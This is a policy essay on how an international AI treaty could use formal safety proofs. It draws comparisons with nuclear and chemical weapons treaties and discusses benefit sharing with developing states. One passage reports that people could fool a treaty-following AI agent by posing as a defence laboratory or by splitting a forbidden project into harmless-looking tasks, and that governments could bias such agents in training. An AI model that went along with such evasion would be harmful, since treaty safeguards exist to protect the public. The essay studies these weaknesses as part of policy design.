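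A rule on the security of model weights would be easier to formalise, because it concerns what leaves a data centre and needs hardly any model of human behaviour. For instance, a small device at the exit could limit how much data goes out each day. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 405 days to remove the 405-gigabyte Llama model mentioned earlier. But a public service with a million customers who each receive 1,000 tokens a day, at about 4 bytes a token, has to send out about 4 gigabytes a day. A thief who could hide the weights in all of that traffic would need only about 101 days.

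China may still object to such a rule, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Roytburg describes open-source AI as part of Beijing's appeal to the rest of the world. The rule would need an exemption for models that a developer has decided to publish, and the United States might then argue that the exemption covered the most dangerous models.

### Political content and weapons

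Political content is different because the two governments impose conflicting duties. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The *AI Action Plan* also recommends that officials test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party positions. If one government requires an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings that the other forbids, no system can satisfy both, so no developer can prove that its system does. Negotiators would have to leave political content out of the treaty or let each country apply its own rules at home.

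Military use would be harder to leave out, because military systems are among the most dangerous. But negotiators have had great trouble agreeing even on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon's directive on the subject defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described the weapons it considered unacceptable much more narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

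A drone that chooses its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if an operator can recall it. It would not fall into China's "unacceptable" category, because the operator can stop it. A ban limited to that category would cover very few weapons that any army would want.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Even if the drafters finish on time, governments will have spent 15 years on a text in ordinary language, which can be much less precise than a formal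 specification.

### The nuclear explosion that nobody defined

Diplomats often leave contentious definitions out of treaties. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

In the early talks, the United States reportedly wanted to allow experiments that released as much energy as about 2 kilograms of TNT, while Russia wanted to allow 10 tonnes and France 100 tonnes or more. The nuclear powers eventually accepted a ban at "zero yield". American officials later said they had thought a technical definition was unnecessary and likely to cause problems.

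"Zero yield" does not literally mean that no nuclear energy is released. In a lump of plutonium, each atom that splits may cause others to split. Let $k$ be the average number of further splits that each one causes. If $k$ is less than 1, the chain reaction dies out, and one initial split leads to a total of

$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

splits. The total is 10 if $k$ is 0.9 and 100 if $k$ is 0.99. Each split releases a little energy, so the yield is tiny but not zero. If $k$ stays above 1, the reaction grows until the material blows apart.

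The United States interprets the treaty as banning experiments in which the reaction grows and allowing those in which it dies out. In 2020, the State Department concluded that Russia had carried out experiments that broke this standard. Russia has denied breaking the ban.

A formal text could have required $k$ to stay below 1 at all times. This would have settled what the parties had promised, and a government could have checked its own experiments by calculation. Other governments would still have needed another way to find out what happened underground at a Russian test site. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of around 500 tonnes, about 250,000 times the yield that the United States originally wanted to allow. In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, and China denied it. A better definition could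 not resolve this dispute, because it is about whether the explosion took place.

Insisting on a definition might also have delayed or prevented the treaty, since a precise limit would have shown each government which experiments it was giving up. The vague wording made signing easier, but it gave American opponents of ratification an objection they still raise, and the treaty has never come into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

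Negotiators who want safety proofs have to define the central term, because nobody can prove a theorem about an undefined one. But they could keep most of the treaty in ordinary language. A broad ban on using AI to cause mass harm, similar to the general purpose criterion for chemicals, could come with an annex of formal rules for a few narrow uses, such as DNA screening. Governments could sign the treaty with a short annex and add rules as they agreed on them. The proofs would cover only the annex, and the parties would still argue about the rest, as they do about nuclear tests.

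### AI agents that interpret the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes another way to use ordinary language. States would commit to deploying AI agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. The agent would interpret the treaty's text itself, much as a lawyer does, so nobody would have to translate it into a formal specification. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

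A treaty-following AI agent could work well where a formal rule is too narrow. Suppose a customer asks the agent how to poison a city's water supply, then asks it to order an unlisted DNA sequence. A screening program that looks only at the sequence might approve the order. The agent could consider the whole conversation and refuse, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids making biological agents for hostile purposes. It could apply the same reasoning to a pathogen that didn't exist when the drafters wrote the convention.

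The main weakness is that nobody can prove the agent will interpret the treaty correctly. If it wrongly allows one in every 10,000 requests for forbidden actions, and it receives 10,000 such requests a day, it will break the treaty about once a day. Testing could show roughly how often this happens in ordinary use, but it would be much less informative about people who try to fool the agent, for example by posing as a defence laboratory or dividing a forbidden project into harmless-looking tasks.

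The agent may also be biased towards the government that controls it. One trained mostly on American legal writing would probably accept the American reading of "zero yield", and one trained mostly on Russian legal writing might not. A government could encourage this bias in training and describe the result as a good-faith interpretation. Rival governments would find the bias hard to prove, since human lawyers also tend to agree with the governments that employ them. The rivals would still need to check that the agent they had examined was the one running.

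A cautious treaty could require approval from two agents, one trained by each side, before an AI system did anything that the treaty might forbid. A commercial DNA supplier could accept this because it would lose only the orders that either agent vetoed, but an army would not, because its rival's agent would see its plans and could veto them.

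## What states without verification expertise would want in return

If the United States and China agreed on a specification, about 190 other governments would have to decide whether to accept it, and few of them have the experts to judge it. Checking a proof takes few resources, but somebody first has to write the specification, build the world model and find the proof, which takes specialists, a lot of computing power and, increasingly, a strong AI model. Europe has many of the specialists, but a few American and Chinese companies have most of the computing power and the best models.

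Suppose the clause covers every system built on a frontier model, and a Kenyan power company wants to use one to manage its grid. It downloads a Chinese model and trains it further on its own records. Any proof that came with the original model no longer applies, because training changes the weights. The company could instead add a gate that blocks any plan that would overload a power line. A proof about the gate would still hold after the training, but that proof relies on a world model, and the only one available may describe the German grid. The company would then have to pay for a new world model and perhaps a new proof, or buy a complete system from a foreign supplier that has both.

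Small developers would find the proofs hardest to afford. If a proof costs $20 million, that is 2 cents per user for a company with a billion users and $20 per user for a company with a million. The clause could therefore allow the leading companies' systems onto the market and keep others off it. Developing countries had similar worries about the nuclear and chemical treaties, and the drafters of both offered them something in return.

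### What Article IV has delivered

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". The drafters did not specify how much exchange this required or who would pay for it.

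Much of the help comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which works in about 150 countries and territories, mostly on medicine, farming and water. In Zanzibar in the 1990s, for example, it helped get rid of tsetse flies, which were spreading a deadly cattle disease. Workers bred the flies, sterilised the males with radiation and released millions of them from aircraft. Wild females that mated with them had no offspring, and by 1997 the main island was free of the flies.

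The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is small for the number of countries it serves. Its fund had a target of €96 million for 2024, or €640,000 each if 150 recipients shared it equally. A single modern radiotherapy machine can cost more than that. Contributions are voluntary, and IAEA figures show that 111 of the 177 member states paid their full share for 2024, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Inspections, by contrast, are funded from the regular budget, which members must pay into. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, has asked for years that technical cooperation funding also be "sufficient, assured and predictable".

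### India's objection

India never accepted the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, a state counts as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified by a little over two years. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up weapons that five other states could keep. Indian governments have called this rule discriminatory since the 1960s. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

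India had mixed motives for refusing to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, but the treaty's cut-off date does favour countries that tested before it. Because India stayed out, its nuclear trade was restricted for decades. In 2008, the main suppliers of nuclear technology made an exception and allowed civil trade, although India still hadn't signed. Another large country might refuse an AI treaty in the hope of getting a similar exception.

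A safety-proof clause could easily end up with its own cut-off date. No frontier model has a proof today, so the leading companies would press negotiators to exempt systems already in use. A company that deployed its model a month before the treaty took effect could then keep selling it, while a Brazilian or Indian competitor that finished a month later would need a proof. Negotiators could avoid this by giving every system, old or new, the same deadline.

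### Fuel that nobody has asked for

Countries that buy reactor fuel abroad worry that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. They could enrich uranium at home, but a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The IAEA therefore keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fuel one large reactor, as a last resort for eligible members. Donors including the European Union, the United States and Kuwait pledged $150 million, enough to cover the reserve's estimated costs until 2036, according to the IAEA's *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

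The plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no state had requested any of the fuel since the bank opened in December 2019. The bank exists for emergencies and the commercial market has kept working, so the lack of requests doesn't mean that it has failed. A more serious weakness is that it serves only countries "with good non-proliferation credentials", as Nuclear Engineering International put it. A government already in a dispute over its nuclear programme is the least likely to qualify, although it has the most reason to fear a fuel cut-off.

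Some developing countries suspected that the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank would be used as an argument against letting them enrich uranium themselves. When the agency's board approved the bank in 2010, no state voted against it, but Brazil, South Africa and four others abstained.

### Article XI and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention reuses the nuclear treaty's wording. Article XI gives the parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes. It also bars them from keeping restrictions on one another that hamper peaceful trade and conflict with the convention.

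The Australia Group, which now includes 42 countries and the European Union, began coordinating export controls in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons through ordinary trade. Its lists cover more chemicals than the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention do, as well as equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors. A member may therefore refuse to sell a legal product to a country that has accepted the convention's inspections.

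Iran, Cuba and others have long argued that this breaks Article XI. They accepted inspections, and in their view they should not also face controls set by a club in which they have no vote. The group's members reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that they use export licences to make sure they don't. Syria's record supports their argument, because Syria secretly kept bombs after joining the convention. But the same caution could justify controls on almost any state, however well it had behaved.

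In August 1992, as governments were completing the Chemical Weapons Convention, an Australian ambassador speaking for the Australia Group said its members would review their export controls, with the aim of lifting them for states that fully complied with the convention. The controls are still in place 34 years later. India, once a critic of such export-control groups, joined the Australia Group in 2018.

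### What the AI plans offer

Most plans for an AI treaty combine help for members with penalties for non-members. *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, proposes giving signatories technical support in managing their AI systems and restricting sales of advanced chips to other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a rule that would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. If certification required staff who could assess safety proofs, many countries would fail because they lack such staff.

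The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would pay part of the monitoring costs, which would be heavy for small economies. Non-members would face a ban on buying chips and import bans on their AI services.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, makes the fullest offer. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and deny chips and cloud computing to states that refused to join. To compensate for the burden of the rules, poorer members could choose among cheap access to frontier models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help shape the package from the beginning, partly because some people in the Global South feel that the nuclear programmes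 fell short, and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

O'Keefe also warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it received. Donors could guard against this by giving only what they can take back, such as access to a model on their own servers. But the recipient would then depend on the donors' goodwill, as it would with reactor fuel.

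In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources to develop AI, access to finished systems and the financial proceeds. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need, but money alone doesn't give them a say in how AI develops. Sharing development resources does more for their independence but also spreads dangerous abilities more widely. The researchers also raise the possibility that sharing is unnecessary because markets are already spreading AI. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. This argument is good for chatbots but weaker for safety proofs, because companies have little commercial reason to model, for example, Lesotho's power grid.

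Others doubt that the leading states would share on fair terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect most sharing to strengthen the United States and China. They point out that countries that let foreign researchers use their genetic resources have usually received little of the benefit, for example when the research leads to products for pandemics. *Sharing the AI Windfall* openly treats sharing as a way for the American government to get agreements it wants.

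Some poorer countries have something to bargain with. Wiaterek and Snoeij mention India, OpenAI's second-largest market. In the Kenyan example, a foreign supplier can't build an accurate world model without the power company's measurements. Indonesia used this kind of leverage in 2007, when it withheld bird flu samples because it couldn't afford the vaccines that foreign companies would make from them. Four years later, governments adopted a framework under which vaccine makers sign contracts to reserve part of their pandemic production for the World Health Organization.

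### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has already set up an institution aimed at these countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, warning that AI could become a "monopoly" (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Iran, Vietnam and Sudan were among the states that signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

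By early August WAICO had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya, but not the United States or India. Its leadership was still unsettled, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Its priorities are training and access to technology, matching suppliers with customers, and support for the UN's work, none of which involves inspections or safety proofs.

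At the launch, Xi Jinping also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the 134 members of the Group of 77 shared the places equally, each would get about seven a year. Most of the trainees would probably study how to use AI rather than how to prove claims about it.

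Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution. At the same event, António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". But Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) links the organisation to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards, and SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. A country that distrusts American specifications would gain little by depending on Chinese ones.

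### A package for the Kenyan power company

A useful offer would have to guard against members leaving and misusing what they had received, and against suppliers cutting off members that had done nothing wrong.

| Part of the package | What it would be used for | If the state leaves | If suppliers cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free proof checkers | Rechecking any proof | It keeps them, with little danger | It keeps them |
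| Shared specifications and world models | Adapting tested work to local conditions | It keeps its copies, some of which might help an attacker | It loses updates |
| An international proving service | Finding proofs for the state's own systems | It loses the service but keeps its proofs | Its proofs hold until the software changes |
| Training and salaries | Judging specifications and models | It keeps the experts | It may lose the salaries |
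| Seats in rule-making | Changing or blocking rules | It loses its vote | It keeps its vote |

The checkers cost almost nothing, since existing ones are free. The library could save far more money, especially if its proofs covered many cases at once. Engineers could prove the gate safe for every grid of a certain type, leaving the details of each grid blank:

$$\text{for all } g\in G \text{ and all plans } p:\quad \text{gate}(g,p)=\text{approve}\;\Rightarrow\; f_\ell(g,p)\le c_\ell(g)\ \text{ for every line } \ell.$$

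Here $G$ is the set of grids the proof covers, $f_\ell$ is the power the plan would send through line $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ is the most power the line can safely carry. The Kenyan company would not need a new proof. Its engineers would measure their lines, confirm that the grid belongs to $G$ and fill in the numbers.

Engineers in these states would still have to measure carefully. A power line that safely carries 400 megawatts on a cool day might carry only 340 on a very hot one, because hot wires sag. If the engineers used the cool-weather limit, the proof-checking gate could approve a plan to send 380 megawatts through the line in a heatwave, since the proof would be valid but based on the wrong limit. Their training should therefore cover local measurement as well as logic.

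For systems that no library proof covered, the company could send its code to the proving service. The company could recheck every proof at home, so it would have to trust the service only to keep the code secret and remain available. Unlike reactor fuel, proofs don't get used up. But a company that updates its software every month would need a new proof every month, and if it lost the service for a year, it would have to run software that lacked a year of security fixes.

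The agency could reduce this risk by owning the service's computers, as the IAEA owns the uranium in Kazakhstan, and by publishing in advance the only grounds on which it could refuse a request. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a broader body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people developers neglect. The leading states would find a proving service easier to accept than the Collaborative because it would share proofs but not the model.

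A seat in rule-making is of little use to a state whose delegates can't understand the draft. The African Union's 55 members could jointly employ 30 specialists. At $200,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year, or about $109,000 per country. Better-paid jobs at AI companies would tempt them, so their salaries would need secure funding. Some governments may prefer to write their own rules. Members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, a Riyadh-based group of states that includes Pakistan, have announced that they are starting to negotiate an AI treaty (Zawya's *Digital Cooperation Organization Concludes 5th General Assembly*).

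The package would not show what the leading powers were running at home, or whether they had declared all of it. To check that, a small state would depend on an agency's inspectors or on reporting chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that outsiders could trust a chip with one guarantee processor from each of two rival blocs, as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. The United States and China are unlikely to collude on most things, but both might benefit from keeping new competitors out of frontier AI.

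### A prover also finds flaws

The proving service would be hard to give away safely, because an AI that can prove software correct can also find its errors. When a prover fails to prove a program correct, it can often produce an input that breaks the program. For example, if the packet filter that accepts e-mail were missing the line that rejects a packet when `i` is too large, a good prover might produce a 64-byte packet whose contents set `i` to 80. An attacker would send the victim the same packet that the filter's author would use to test a repair.

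Accepting code only from its owner would not stop attackers from using the service to find flaws. Much of the world's important software is open source, so an attacker could copy it, rename a few things and submit it as their own. The service could hide the details and answer only "proved" or "not proved", but honest users would then learn much less from a failure, and attackers could still locate flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts that the service can prove separately, and one contains a flaw. An attacker submits half of them, sees whether the service can prove them all, and keeps halving the group that contains the flaw. Since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, ten answers are enough to find it.

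The service could report each flaw to the software's maintainers and make the client wait 90 days for an answer. Security researchers already handle their discoveries in a similar way. However, an honest client, such as a power company, would lose three months, and the service would build up a list of unrepaired flaws in software all over the world. Intelligence agencies, including the host country's, would want that list.

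Clare and colleagues consider defensive uses of AI safer to share than most others, which is true of finished products. If the agency gave the Kenyan company a firewall and a gate that already had proofs, an attacker could learn little from them. But the company would still depend on others for anything new, much as a country that receives reactor fuel depends on the countries that enrich it. The members that most want independence would ask for the prover, and the leading states would have real security reasons, as well as commercial ones, to refuse.

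### Whether the clause would entrench the leaders

The case against the clause is strong. The states with the most experts would write the specifications, probably with their own companies' systems in mind, and those companies could spread the cost of proofs over a billion users. These states could also call their export controls a safety measure, promise to lift them and never do so, as happened with chemicals. Military exemptions would mostly help the countries with the most advanced military AI. A developing country would give up the chance to build frontier systems freely in exchange for training courses. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance must also mean access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

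The best reply is that small states are worse off without proofs. A Kenyan regulator who doubts an American or Chinese model now has to rely largely on the developer's own tests, but could recheck a proof without asking anyone's permission. The clause would also apply first to the countries leading in AI, because it covers only systems above the threshold. Most AI systems that a small country builds for itself would stay below it and need no proof.

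AI is also making proofs cheaper. Language models supervised by individual programmers now write proofs that once took teams of specialists, and Clare and colleagues report that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. If the cost of a proof fell from $20 million to $200,000, the company with a million users would pay 20 cents per user instead of $20. Its large competitor would still pay a thousandth as much, but the difference would hardly matter.

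That calculation assumes that the whole $20 million goes on finding the proof. Suppose instead that $19 million pays for the specification and the world model, and only $1 million for the proof. Making the proof a hundred times cheaper would then reduce the total to

$$19+\frac{1}{100}=19.01\text{ million dollars},$$

and the small company would still pay about $19 a user. AI may help people to draft world models too, but somebody still has to measure the power lines and decide which risks are acceptable. Recent successes in mathematics and software are little evidence that this part is getting cheap.

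A developing country that wanted to join should therefore bargain hardest to get the shared library, and the money to adapt it, before the restrictions begin. It could, for example, refuse to be bound until the library and the proving service had produced valid proofs for 50 systems from countries other than the United States and China. This would delay the treaty. The leading states might object that the danger was too urgent for a delay, but they could shorten it by paying for the work.
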